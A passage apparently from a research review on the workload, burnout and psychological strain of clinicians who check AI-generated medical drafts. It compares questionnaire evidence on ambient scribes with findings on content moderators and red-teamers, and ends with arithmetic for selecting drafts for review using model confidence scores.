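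Reviewing text also takes time that a doctor could spend seeing patients. Editing 20 notes a day would take 90 minutes, enough for six 15-minute appointments. A salary of $150 an hour does not measure what those appointments are worth to patients, particularly where people wait weeks to see a doctor. But if the doctor would otherwise have spent two hours writing the notes by hand, the scribe has freed 30 minutes, enough for two more appointments.

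## Workload and burnout measured with questionnaires

Record-system logs measure how long clinicians spend on a note but not how tired it leaves them, which can differ greatly between clinicians who spend the same time. Researchers therefore ask clinicians to rate how demanding the work was and how exhausted they feel. Clinicians who use scribes usually report less load and less exhaustion than before. But the questionnaires don't measure how much of the remaining load comes from checking the output, so researchers can't use them to tell how much strain human review causes.

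### What the scales ask

The most common measure of mental workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People use it to rate a task on six dimensions, which *A new global and comprehensive model for ICU ventilator performances evaluation* explains. Mental demand is the thinking and deciding a task requires, physical demand is the bodily activity, and temporal demand is the time pressure. Effort is how hard people had to work to reach the required standard, and performance is how well they think they did. Frustration includes feeling insecure, discouraged or irritated.

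In the full version, people then compare the dimensions two at a time and choose the one that mattered more for the task, as *Quantifying the effects of training in lung transplantation* describes. These 15 comparisons determine each dimension's weight in the total score. Many researchers skip this step and use the unweighted, or "raw", score. The two scores correlate closely, according to *Assessment of Healthcare Provider Workload in Neonatal Resuscitation*.

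Workload scores usually run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a heavier load. The neonatal study cites a median of 50.6 for medical tasks and reports a typical score of 34 for its own participants, who were resuscitating newborn babies. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 61.3 on a related scale for clinicians' work in the electronic record. The scores are more useful for comparing the same people doing the same task under different conditions than for judging whether work in the record is harder than resuscitating a baby.

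Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, treat 10 points as the smallest change in NASA-TLX score that matters, a threshold they attribute to human factors research. The threshold may not apply equally well to every clinical task. Said, Gozdzik and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, noted that few studies had tested the questionnaire's validity in health care.

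The Physician Task Load scale adapts four items from NASA-TLX. Garcia and colleagues report scores from 0 to 100, but other researchers may add up the four items, which makes the same change look four times as large.

Burnout scales cover the job as a whole. The Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index has four questions on work exhaustion, scored from 0 to 4, and a separate part on feeling disengaged from other people. Other studies use a short survey called the Mini-Z or a single question, and report the share of clinicians who count as burned out. Gong and colleagues give no smallest important change for any of these scales, so it is hard to tell how much a 0.3-point drop in exhaustion matters to a clinician. None of the scales covers guilt or distress after a missed error.

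### Lower load and less burnout with scribes

Gong and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of 2,885 health professionals in seven countries. Thirteen studies covered ambient scribes, three covered AI for medical images, and three covered decision support such as alerts. One tested drafted replies to patients. The last tested an app that offered nurses personalized help with burnout, which did not involve checking a model's output.

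Gong and colleagues combined results only for what they classed as ambient scribes.

| Outcome | Studies | Pooled change with the tool | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 2 | 1.29 standard deviations lower | 2.16 lower to 0.42 lower |
| Time pressure | 2 | 1.46 standard deviations lower | 2.81 lower to 0.11 lower |
| Mental demand | 2 | 1.29 standard deviations lower | 3.64 lower to 1.07 higher |
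| Work exhaustion, 0 to 4 | 3 | 0.35 points lower | 0.58 lower to 0.12 lower |
| Burnout | 3 | Odds ratio 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.86 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a fall of 1.29 standard deviations means that the average clinician with a scribe reports less effort than about 90% of clinicians did before, which is a large effect. Mental demand fell by the same amount on average, but its interval includes an increase. This uncertainty matters for human review because checking is mostly thinking and deciding, which the mental demand item covers.

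The results for effort, time pressure and mental demand come from the same two studies, neither of which had a control group. One took place at Sutter Health, which had invested in Abridge, the maker of the scribe being tested. The participants in that study were chosen champions of the tool, and enthusiasm for it could have lowered their ratings on all three measures.

The exhaustion result has stronger support because two of its three studies were randomized trials. Lukac and colleagues compared two scribes with usual care among 238 physicians, and exhaustion fell by 0.27 points. Afshar and colleagues followed 66 clinicians for 24 weeks and found a fall of 0.44, though their score also included disengagement. The third study, Garcia's, tested drafted replies rather than a scribe. The pooled result therefore combines two kinds of tool and two slightly different scores, but scores fell in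 all three studies.

For burnout, the odds ratio compares the odds of being burned out after the scribe's introduction with the odds before. The odds are the share of doctors who are burned out divided by the share who aren't. If half the doctors in a clinic were burned out before, an odds ratio of 0.47 would correspond to a drop to 32%. The confidence interval, 0.25 to 0.86, describes the uncertainty about the average effect and corresponds to a share between 20% and 46%.

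A hospital deciding whether to buy a scribe needs to know what could happen at its own site, which may not be average. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, comparable setting is likely to fall, runs from 0.06 to 3.82. In the same clinic, the share of burned-out doctors could be from 6% to 79%. A hospital therefore can't predict from the pooled result whether burnout among its own staff will fall.

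Burnout fell in all three studies, by 13.1, 21.2 and 21.6 percentage points, so the interval isn't evidence that scribes cause burnout anywhere. The interval is wide mainly because three studies give very little information about how much the effect varies from place to place. With three studies, the formula extends the interval by 12.7 standard errors in each direction, compared with about two when there are many studies. A few more studies with similar results would narrow it considerably.

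All three studies also compared clinicians before and after they started using a scribe, without a control group, and more studies of the same kind wouldn't solve that problem. Clinicians may volunteer for a scribe when their paperwork is at its worst, and some would feel better a few months later anyway. The largest study, by You and colleagues, enrolled 1,430 clinicians, nearly half of those in the review, but its burnout figure comes from the 265 at one hospital group who answered both surveys. Clinicians who disliked the scribe may have been less likely to answer the second survey.

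### How large the fall in workload is

Gong and colleagues report that scribes reduced NASA-TLX scores by 24 to 40 points, far more than their 10-point threshold. But some of the studies behind this range appear to use different scales.

In *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load*, by Hudson and colleagues, forty clinicians worked one clinic session with a scribe and a comparable session without it, in random order. After each session they rated effort, mental demand and time pressure. The total was 221 without the scribe and 118 with it, so it can't be a score out of 100. If it is the sum of three ratings of up to 100 each, the average rating was 73.7 without the scribe and 39.3 with it, a difference of about 34 points.

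In Lukac's trial, physician task load fell by 39.9 points with one scribe and 31.7 with the other, but the scale is again unclear. Gong and colleagues treat these as points out of 100. If Lukac and colleagues added up the four items, the maximum would be 400, and the falls would be about 10 and 8 points out of 100. This trial, the best designed, would then have found an effect close to the smallest that matters.

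Olson and colleagues studied 263 clinicians at six health systems, without a control group, and reported a fall of 2.64. *Large Language Models in Surgery* gives their scale as 10 points, so the fall is about 26 out of 100. If the reading of Lukac's scale is right, Olson's uncontrolled study found more than twice the effect of Lukac's parallel randomized trial. Hudson's study was also randomized and found the largest fall of the three, but each clinician used the scribe for only one session, when it was new.

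### One study of drafted replies

Only one study in the review, an early one, tested a language model on patient messages. Garcia and colleagues gave 162 clinicians at Stanford access to replies drafted by GPT-4 for five weeks in the summer of 2023. Among the 73 who answered surveys before and after, average task load fell from 61.3 to 47.3 and work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62. The study had no control group.

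A 14-point fall would matter by Gong's threshold, but usage records make it hard to attribute all of it to the drafts. Physicians and advanced practice providers in gastroenterology used an average of 1.1 drafts each over the five weeks. Even if the 21 who answered the surveys had used all the drafts used by their group of 58, they would have averaged only about three each. Yet their task load fell by 16 points, from 64.7 to 48.5. More of them would also advise colleagues against the tool than would recommend it.

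Something else must explain at least part of the drop in their scores. Garcia and colleagues mention the tool's novelty and people's tendency to respond differently when they know they are in a study. A quieter few weeks in the clinic could also have contributed. Without a control group, there is no way to separate these causes from the effect of the drafts.

Nurses in the same department used the drafts much more, 45 each on average, and their task load fell by 21 points. This is consistent with a real benefit, but only ten nurses answered. Garcia and colleagues suggest that the drafts may have helped without saving time, because editing can be less tiring than writing. Some clinicians disagreed, including one who wrote that the tool was "just piling on top of the work that we are already doing".

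### Tools that raised load or reading time

Two studies in the review found the opposite of what hospitals hope for. Neither tool was a large language model.

Kandaswamy and colleagues studied software that warns staff in a paediatric emergency department about possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Gong and colleagues, scores on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire rose from 43 to 57 among 40 clinicians and nurses. This increase moved the task from below the usual load for medical work to above it.

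Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2023) observed radiologists at one department reading 50 prostate MRI scans before the department introduced detection software and 41 afterwards (*Prospective effects of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system for prostate imaging*). For cases that looked highly suspicious, average reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. Across all cases, the time for the whole workflow rose only from 17.0 to 18.8 minutes, an increase that could be due to chance. The radiologists reported no change in workload or stress.

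The radiologists took almost 50% longer to read the suspicious scans, but the questionnaire detected no change in workload. They may have found the extra minutes easy, or the scale may have been too blunt to detect a difference in so few cases. The suspicious scans in the second period could also have been harder. Whatever the reason, a clinic that relied on workload ratings alone would have missed the considerable increase in reading time.

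Alerts and detection software can add load, while scribes reduce it. Gong and colleagues suggest that the work of checking explains the difference, but clinicians have to check a scribe's notes too. A simpler explanation is that scribes replace writing with checking, whereas alerts add checking without removing any work. This would also fit a simulation by Sanderson and colleagues, in which load fell from 64.5 to 57.1 when software replaced paper guidance on blood transfusion for badly injured children.

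If this explanation is right, a language model that gives unrequested advice could affect workload more like the sepsis alert than like a scribe. The physician would still have to examine the patient and reach a diagnosis, and would also have to check the advice. None of the 21 studies tested such a tool.

### The missing measure of checking

Verification burden is the mental work of checking outputs against the record, the evidence and one's own judgment. Gong and colleagues asked whether AI reduces clinicians' mental work or moves it from writing to checking. They could not answer because none of the 21 studies measured verification burden with a validated instrument.

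The total NASA-TLX score doesn't show how much of a doctor's load comes from writing and how much comes from checking. In this invented example, the load is the sum of the two, and a researcher would see only the total in the last column.

| Invented doctor | Writing | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scribe | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| With the scribe, checks carefully | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| With the scribe, hardly checks | 10 | 5 | 15 |

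In the second row, the load from checking more than doubles, but the total falls by 20 points. In the third row, the total falls twice as far because the doctor hardly reads the drafts. On the questionnaire, the scribe therefore appears most helpful to the doctor who is most likely to let an error through. This concern is realistic because most of the physicians in the simulated inbox called the drafts helpful while missing two thirds of the errors. Gong and colleagues point out that neither randomized trial of scribes measured the accuracy of the finished notes or harm to patients, so the trials can't rule out this problem.

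A single rating also combines several kinds of checking work. Under the official guidance described in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, clinicians who use scribes have to learn how the product tends to fail, compare the note with their memory or a transcript, correct omissions and misplaced negatives, decide which errors matter clinically, and file the note under their own name. A doctor might find correcting the text easy but remembering what the patient said very hard.

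The short versions of NASA-TLX could miss some of this strain. Hudson and colleagues chose effort, mental demand and time pressure because these seemed most relevant to writing notes, and Gong's pooled workload results cover the same three items. Both leave out performance and frustration, which includes feeling insecure. A clinician who signs a note without being sure it is right might report that unease under one of the missing items.

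*Evidence on artificial intelligence-assisted clinical documentation and healthcare workers’ emotional wellbeing*, a broader review, found that AI reduced the work of producing notes more consistently than it reduced the overall burden of documentation. Several of the studies it covered described new work in reviewing drafts, correcting mistakes and watching for omissions. The review suggests this shift could explain why workload often improved while findings on burnout were mixed. This explanation is plausible, but the review can't test it without separate scores for writing notes and checking them.

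*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of emergency departments, comes closer to separating them. It compared notes that the same clinicians wrote with and without a scribe at 14 sites. With the scribe, clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note but spent about as long editing. Editing time excluded the initial writing or dictation, so it mainly covers reviewing and revising a draft. It could miss some of the time clinicians spent reading a long draft, because the software stopped counting after a minute without keyboard or mouse activity.

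The same study's evidence on workload is much weaker. NASA-TLX scores fell by 40.2 points, but only 25 of 329 clinicians answered before the scribe was introduced and 15 afterwards, and they were mostly different people. Those 15 may have been the scribe's keenest users. Kashiouris and colleagues note that clinicians have new responsibilities to review, edit and sign the scribe's notes, but the three NASA-TLX items in their survey did not measure that work separately.

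The three physicians who reviewed drafted reports for Zhang and colleagues did compare reviewing with writing by hand, but not on a validated scale.

Researchers may be able to measure the workload of review better without a new questionnaire. They can use NASA-TLX for any task, so they could ask clinicians to rate the review step on its own, immediately after finishing it. They would also need to plant errors in some of the drafts and count how many the clinicians corrected. Clinicians might report a low workload because checking was easy or because they did little of it, and the count would help distinguish the two.

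## Surveys and interviews on distress, responsibility and resilience

Reviewing model outputs can strain clinicians in several ways. The checking may be tedious and rushed, and clinicians may have to answer for harm that a more careful reading would have prevented. Some material, such as a suicidal person's conversation with a chatbot, is also distressing to read. A clinic needs to know which of these strains its reviewers face, because more time would do little to relieve the distress of reading about suicide all day.

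Literature searches up to October 2026 found no study that measured anxiety, guilt or trauma symptoms in people who review the medical outputs of language models. Surveys and interviews show that clinicians leave some outputs unchecked and worry about liability. The evidence that missed errors and distressing material cause psychological harm comes mainly from studies of clinicians after medical errors and of people who remove harmful posts from websites.

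### Checking under time pressure

For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at the largest referral hospital in western Romania between January and March 2026. They invited 315 physicians, residents, nurses and public health specialists, and analysed answers from 126. Of these, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. Most used ChatGPT, and their most common tasks were discharge summaries and letters to other clinicians.

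On average, these users estimated that they checked 70.3% of outputs line by line before putting them in a patient's record (standard deviation 17.5 percentage points). Stoiacovici and colleagues don't report how many users checked everything, but with that average and standard deviation, at most 14 of the 56 (25%) can have answered 100%. By their own estimates, then, at least three quarters left some outputs without a full check, and the real share may be higher because people tend to overstate how careful they are.

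Thirty-six users (64.3%) had found an error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety. They said they checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for users who had never found such an error. Finding an error may make people more careful, but people who check more also have more chances to find errors. Users who trusted the tools more tended to check less, though the correlation was modest.

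The unchecked outputs may have been the least risky ones, and Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't distinguish such sensible selection from complacency. It also can't show whether checking wears people out. After adjustment for differences between the groups, users scored 1.7 points lower than non-users on a 54-point scale of emotional exhaustion, but the confidence interval ran from 5.9 points lower to 2.5 points higher.

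Miura and colleagues warn that checking can become invisible labour that nobody schedules or staffs. Higher expectations could make this worse. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses*, interviewed 34 nurses in China who used chatbots, risk scores and other AI tools. Some described managers who raised performance targets because of the technology, and colleagues who competed to produce more. If managers use the time saved on drafting to require more drafts, nurses have less time to check each one. The interviews can't show how common these pressures are.

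Clinicians interviewed for *Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care* found irrelevant suggestions and frequent alerts frustrating, and some felt psychologically burdened by pressure to agree with the AI's recommendations. *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI* surveyed 600 physicians, and 44.2% agreed that doctors' confusion over an AI's logic creates stress. The question was about doctors in general, so the figure doesn't measure how many respondents were stressed themselves.

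The study that comes closest to measuring distress is about alerts. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, the city where Stoiacovici's survey also took place. It included questions about pressure to follow a system's recommendation against their own judgement. Nurses who were more tired of alerts were more likely to say they would override them. Moral distress, which people feel when they know the right thing to do but feel prevented from doing it, partly accounted for the link.

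The link through moral distress was weaker among nurses who felt safe speaking up in their team. The nurses answered all the questions at the same time, so the survey can't show what caused what. The hospital's tools mainly produced risk scores and prompts, with some automatic text suggestions, so the results may not apply to nurses who review whole drafts.

### Elish's argument about blame

In March 1979, the nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began losing cooling water through a valve that had jammed open. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

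Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operators' mistake only partly explains the accident. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to judge it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. A clogged pipe that helped start the accident had caused trouble for weeks, but managers chose not to shut down the reactor. The operators received most of the blame, although designers and managers had created the conditions for their mistake.

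Elish compares the operators to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person who serves as a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology. Elish argues that blame tends to fall on the person closest to the accident, even if that person had limited control over the system. She doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

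She makes a similar argument about Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes her explanation that the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification process recognised, so only the pilots could be found at fault. The paper applies this argument to a nurse whom a hospital blames for failing to catch a chatbot's recommendation of a harmful drug. A language model that writes a false sentence hasn't broken down in the usual sense either. If the vendor's instructions tell clinicians to check every output, an investigator may find that only the nurse breached procedure.

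Elish draws on a few well-known accidents and the press coverage of them. These cases show how blame can shift to an operator, but not how often this happens, and the nurse in *Unsafe at any AUC* is only an illustration. The concern is still reasonable in American medicine, where the medical boards' rules carry penalties for physicians and not for developers.

Whether it is fair to blame a reviewer depends on the case. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests asking whether the person could practically have acted differently and understood the situation well enough. The physicians who missed the child's ketoacidosis in the simulated inbox had the signs in front of them, so it is fair to hold them partly responsible. A doctor with two minutes to approve a summary of a 400-page record couldn't have read the record, and a hospital that set that schedule would share the blame for a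 missed error.

### Worry about liability

In the Romanian survey, 25% of regular users feared legal liability, compared with 50% of the other staff. The most worried people may have avoided the tools. If so, a hospital that required everyone to use them would have more anxious reviewers than a survey of its current users would suggest.

*Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* reports interviews about AI in psychiatry. One participant imagined a psychiatrist who trusted the machine with a patient who then died by suicide, and said, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault." British general practitioners surveyed for *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* asked who would take the blame for mistakes.

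Some clinicians also worry about the consequences of rejecting the AI's advice. One British GP expected patients to sue over tests that ChatGPT had suggested but the doctor had not ordered. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three of 20 interviewees raised the legal risk of not following a recommendation. Two others thought AI could help doctors defend their decisions by documenting the reasons for them.

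*Large Language Models in Surgery* cites evidence that the public is significantly more likely than physicians to hold the physician responsible for errors in AI-assisted care. Clinicians may therefore have reason to expect less sympathy from patients than from colleagues.

These answers show that some clinicians worry about liability, but not how much it troubles them. A doctor who ticks "fear of liability" on a survey may think no more about it, or may lie awake after approving a message. Most of the interviews also covered medical AI in general, including risk scores and diagnostic tools.

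### Distress after a medical error

According to *Understanding the Second Victim Phenomenon Among Healthcare Workers in an Italian Hospital*, Albert Wu coined the term "second victim" in 2000 for a health worker traumatized by an error that harms a patient. Common reactions include anxiety, guilt and loss of self-esteem. Some clinicians become more aware and communicate better afterwards, but others constantly fear making another mistake, and some leave the profession.

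*Repercussions of the second victim phenomenon on health care workers* lists 39 longer-term effects that researchers have reported, including post-traumatic stress disorder, intrusive memories, heavier drinking and suicidal thoughts. The list doesn't show how common each effect is. *The second victim phenomenon in medical education* reports that surveys in German-speaking countries have put the prevalence as high as 89% of health workers, though not all of those workers necessarily had lasting symptoms.

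A reviewer who approves a wrong dose and later learns that the patient bled could well react in the same way. One definition of moral injury is lasting guilt or shame after a serious breach of one's moral beliefs, including a failure to prevent such a breach. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) argues that military operators can suffer moral injury when they take the blame for a failure that had wider causes. The argument is theoretical, and nobody appears to have tested it on clinicians who review model outputs.

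Reviewers who miss an error might feel less guilt than other clinicians because they did not write it, or more because their task was to catch it. Many will never find out that they missed something, so their strain may be worry about what they could have approved. Those who do find out may become so cautious that they spend much longer on each draft and reject correct text.

Nurses may be more exposed to this kind of distress. In *Uncovering unmet needs in healthcare teams*, a survey about adverse events, nurses reported more stress than physicians and were more likely to feel that their supervisors blamed them. A clinic that adopts Miura's proposal to have nurses review drafts first should therefore decide in advance how it will treat a nurse who misses an error.

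### What content moderators can tell us about distressing material

Content moderators decide whether to remove posts that users or software have reported as harmful. They may have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and make thousands in a shift. The material includes violence, hate speech and the sexual abuse of children.

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports a survey of 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. The CORE-10, a questionnaire on anxiety, depression, trauma and other problems in the past week, showed moderate to severe distress in 24.4%. A third (33.75%) scored high enough to suggest clinical depression, and 28.8% had low wellbeing on a separate scale. The abstract appears to swap the figures for distress and low wellbeing.

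An earlier survey that Spence and DeMarco describe found moderate to severe distress in 34.6% of moderators. It recruited people anonymously online, and moderators harmed by the work may have been more likely to respond. The newer survey is less prone to this bias because 80% of the company's moderators took part. But it left out people who had already quit, and it had no comparison group in other jobs, so it can't show how much of the distress came from moderation. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

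The best evidence that distressing content affects moderators comes from comparing them with one another. Those who saw such content every day scored 4.7 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less than once a month. They also scored 8.9 points higher on a scale of secondary trauma, the trauma symptoms people can develop from exposure to other people's suffering.

Moderators who saw distressing content weekly or monthly scored about the same as those who rarely saw it, so daily exposure may be the main danger. But the survey asked how often people saw content they found distressing, and someone who is already depressed may find more content distressing.

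None of the studies described here measured symptoms in data labellers, who tag or rate text and images so that developers can train models. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) discusses red-teamers, a related group who try to make a model produce harmful output so that its developer can fix the problem. In interviews and press accounts, some red-teamers described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. Testers in a study by the AI developer Anthropic felt positive about the work.

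Red-teamers often play the part of someone with harmful intentions. Pendse and colleagues think this may affect them differently than just reading would. They cite an experiment in which people gave pretend electric shocks to a virtual learner. Participants knew the learner wasn't real, but they showed physical signs of stress even when it appeared only as text. Text on a screen can therefore be stressful, at least for someone taking part in the exchange.

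A physician who grades advice about anticoagulants has a very different job from a moderator. The physician reads about kidney function and doses, has years of training in the subject, and needs minutes rather than seconds for each case. A hospital can therefore infer almost nothing about this physician from rates of distress among moderators. The physician is more likely to suffer from rushed checking or from fear of approving a dangerous dose.

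Reading chats about suicide or self-harm is closer to content moderation, because the material itself can be upsetting. The psychiatrists and psychologists who graded responses for OpenAI, for example, read about psychosis and suicide. If a chat comes from a real person, a reviewer who reads it days later may also wonder what happened to that person and have no way to help. Posing as a suicidal patient to test a chatbot, as a psychiatrist might, is closer to red-teaming.

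Clinical training could protect clinicians who grade model outputs, but they usually can't respond to the patient as they could in a consulting room. It is unknown whether their symptoms resemble those of moderators. Researchers could find out by having the same clinicians grade batches of suicide-related chats and batches of ordinary drug advice, and measuring their distress after each.

### What resilience means and what it can't show

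In this research, resilience means a person's ability to recover from stress. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires that include statements such as "I am not easily discouraged by failure." TaskUs, a company that supplies moderators to other businesses, uses the idea in both hiring and training. It screens applicants with a psychological test and offers those it hires regular sessions, held during paid working time, on coping with stress.

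*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 of these moderators. The table gives their average scores by length of employment.

| Scale | 0–3 months | 5–10 months | 11–16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress (10 to 50) | 21.1 | 21.5 | 21.2 |
| Burnout (10 to 50) | 17.5 | 18.7 | 18.0 |
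| Resilience (0 to 40) | 35.5 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| Perceived stress (0 to 40) | 12.0 | 13.8 | 15.1 |

Secondary traumatic stress, the main target of the training, hardly changed. Burnout rose slightly and resilience fell slightly, although the abstract calls both changes a "decline". Savio and colleagues, who all work for TaskUs, conclude that moderators in the programme were not at significant risk of increasing distress from the work.

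The results don't support such a reassuring conclusion. Every moderator could attend the sessions, so there was no comparison group, and the scores might have been the same without the sessions. Only 131 of the 311 moderators have scores for the last period. Their average score for secondary traumatic stress in the first months was 20.2, and the average for the other 180 works out at about 21.8. Some of the 180 had joined too recently to reach the last period, but others may have left because the job was too much for them.

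The figures for perceived stress are even harder to interpret. TaskUs added that scale late, so nobody answered it in both the first and the last period. The rise from 12.0 to 15.1 could therefore reflect either growing stress or a different group of moderators.

### Supports for reviewers

The Spence survey gives some reason to limit how often people see distressing material, but it didn't test a limit. Savio and colleagues cite several studies in which blurring or filtering images reduced moderators' negative feelings without making them less efficient. These methods have no obvious equivalent for someone who has to read every sentence of a chat. A manager could instead alternate suicide-related chats with other work so that nobody reads them every day, though none of the studies described here tested this.

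Breaks can help, but what people do in them may matter. Savio and colleagues describe a study in which experienced moderators reported more stress after researchers showed them cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks. The researchers suggested that long exposure had changed how these moderators reacted to cheerful images. A plain break away from the screen might work better, though the study does not show this.

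The evidence on counselling is mixed. Moderators in the Spence survey who used their employer's wellbeing services had less secondary trauma than those who did not, but their general distress was no lower. Earlier surveys found no significant benefit on either measure. Most participants (60.6%) said the services made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought the services had improved their mental health.

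Participants who doubted that the services were confidential were more distressed. Distress may make people more suspicious, but employers still have good reason to guarantee confidentiality, because a reviewer who has just missed a serious error may not talk openly to a counsellor who reports to management.

*Uncovering unmet needs in healthcare teams* reports that 52% of clinicians who had been involved in adverse events said talking with colleagues had eased their stress. This is their own impression, and there was no comparison group, but such conversations require few resources and are unlikely to do harm. Among reviewers of model outputs, they could also reveal recurring errors.

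Authority to reject an output may matter most to people who are accountable for it. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 members of the public supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software blocked the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one available. The drone crashed in the last emergency whatever participants did. Those with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

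Participants could also refuse every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this option a pseudo-choice because refusing could not save the drone. A "reject" button could also be a pseudo-choice for a doctor who would have to stay late to write the reply by hand. To have a real choice, reviewers need time to do the task another way and managers who accept the delay.

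If having a real choice makes people feel more responsible, it could also make them feel guiltier after a mistake, even though it makes blaming them fairer. Faas and colleagues measured how responsible participants felt, but not how distressed they were, and the participants knew that no real drone would crash.

Miura and colleagues propose protected time for reviewers and training on common errors. Clear rules would also help, since only about a fifth of the staff in the Romanian survey knew of any institutional guidance on generative AI. No trial described here has tested whether protected time or clearer rules reduce reviewers' distress.

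### The objection to selecting resilient people

Pendse and colleagues treat psychological harm to red-teamers as a workplace hazard, like an unsafe machine, which the employer has a duty to find and reduce. On this view, an employer that hires people for their resilience may be choosing workers who can bear the hazard instead of reducing it. If one of them breaks down, the employer can treat this as a personal weakness, which would again blame the nearest person for a problem with the system.

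An employer can reply that some hazards will remain however well it designs the work. Somebody has to read chats about suicide to find out whether a chatbot responds safely. The material also affects people differently, and Spence and DeMarco cite a review that found more secondary trauma among lawyers with a personal history of trauma. Telling applicants exactly what they will read, and teaching them ways to cope, may spare some harm. Pendse and colleagues also favour individual strategies alongside organisational ones, partly because institutions change slowly and workers need help now.

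The reply justifies honest recruitment and voluntary training, provided that the employer also limits exposure. It gives less support to screening, because staff who know that their employer selects for resilience may hide their symptoms, which would make the hazard harder to detect. A clinic could instead protect vulnerable people by letting any reviewer decline suicide-related material without giving a reason or losing pay.

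Resilience matters little for a physician who checks drug advice, because even a calm reviewer will miss errors when given two minutes for a twenty-minute check. Selecting for calm could even do harm if it favours people who worry less about what they might have missed, since some of that worry may prompt doctors to open the chart.

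## Methods for picking out contested cases

In selective review, a clinic checks fewer drafts but checks each one more carefully. A rule determines which drafts a person checks, and the rest go out unread except for those in a random audit. The rule may flag a draft because its correctness is in doubt, which makes it a contested case, or because an error in it would cause serious harm.

### How good the selection has to be

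With two-minute reviews of all 10,000 drafts, the invented clinic spent $50,000 and caught 70 of the 200 serious errors. Suppose it now reviews only a flagged 10% of the drafts, and these 1,000 contain 140 of the errors (70%). Clinicians spend ten minutes on each flagged draft, at $25 per draft, and find 60% of the errors in them. The clinic then catches 84 errors for $25,000, or about $298 each. It misses the other 116, of which 56 were in drafts that clinicians reviewed and 60 were in drafts that nobody read.

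To see when this works in general, let s be the share of all errors that fall in the flagged drafts. With E errors in total, full review catches d_old × E of them and selective review catches s × d_new × E, where d_old and d_new are the two detection rates. E cancels, so selective review catches more when

s × d_new > d_old.

In the example, 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which is more than 0.35. The number of flagged drafts doesn't appear in the condition and affects only the cost. To meet the condition with a 60% detection rate, the flagged drafts must contain at least 58% of the errors. If the clinic flagged 10% of drafts at random, they would contain about 20 errors and reviewers would catch 12.

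The 60% is invented, but it should be higher than 35% because reviewers have five times as long, and because the rare-target effect should be weaker when 14% of the drafts they see are wrong instead of 2%. A clinic could also keep spending $50,000 and give each flagged draft the twenty-minute check, which found 90% of errors in the earlier example. This would catch 126 errors at about $397 each.

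### The model's confidence

The simplest signal is the model's stated confidence. A prompt asks the model how sure it is or allows it to decline to answer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* lists a 2026 paper by Cocchieri and colleagues whose title states the main difficulty: "LLMs (almost) never abstain under medical uncertainty".

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found the same reluctance in models that graded answers. Seven of the nine models declined to grade in at most 0.51% of cases, and two of the strongest never declined. Physicians declined more often as they found the questions harder. At a rate of 0.51%, the clinic would flag 51 drafts. Even if all 51 were wrong, they would account for only about a quarter of the 200 errors.

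Developers can also calculate a confidence score for each output from the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers. The clinic can then set a score below which a person checks the output. Coverage is the share of outputs released without that check, and risk is the share of released outputs that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve shows the risk at each level of coverage when the lowest-scoring outputs are sent for review first. If the scores are useful, risk falls as coverage shrinks, because errors are concentrated among the lowest-scoring outputs. In the clinic's example, risk is 2% at full coverage and 0.67% at 90% coverage.

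The curve also gives the share of errors flagged. If R(c) is the risk at coverage c, then

s = 1 − c × R(c) / R(1).

For the clinic this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.0067 / 0.02, or 70%.

*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) compared three ways of getting probabilities from AlpaCare-7B, a small medical model. It ranked the answers by how widely the model spread probability over the options. The formula above gives the last two columns of the table.

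| Method | Risk at full coverage | Risk at 80% coverage | Errors flagged | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-SMC | 21% | 13% | about 50% | about 50% |
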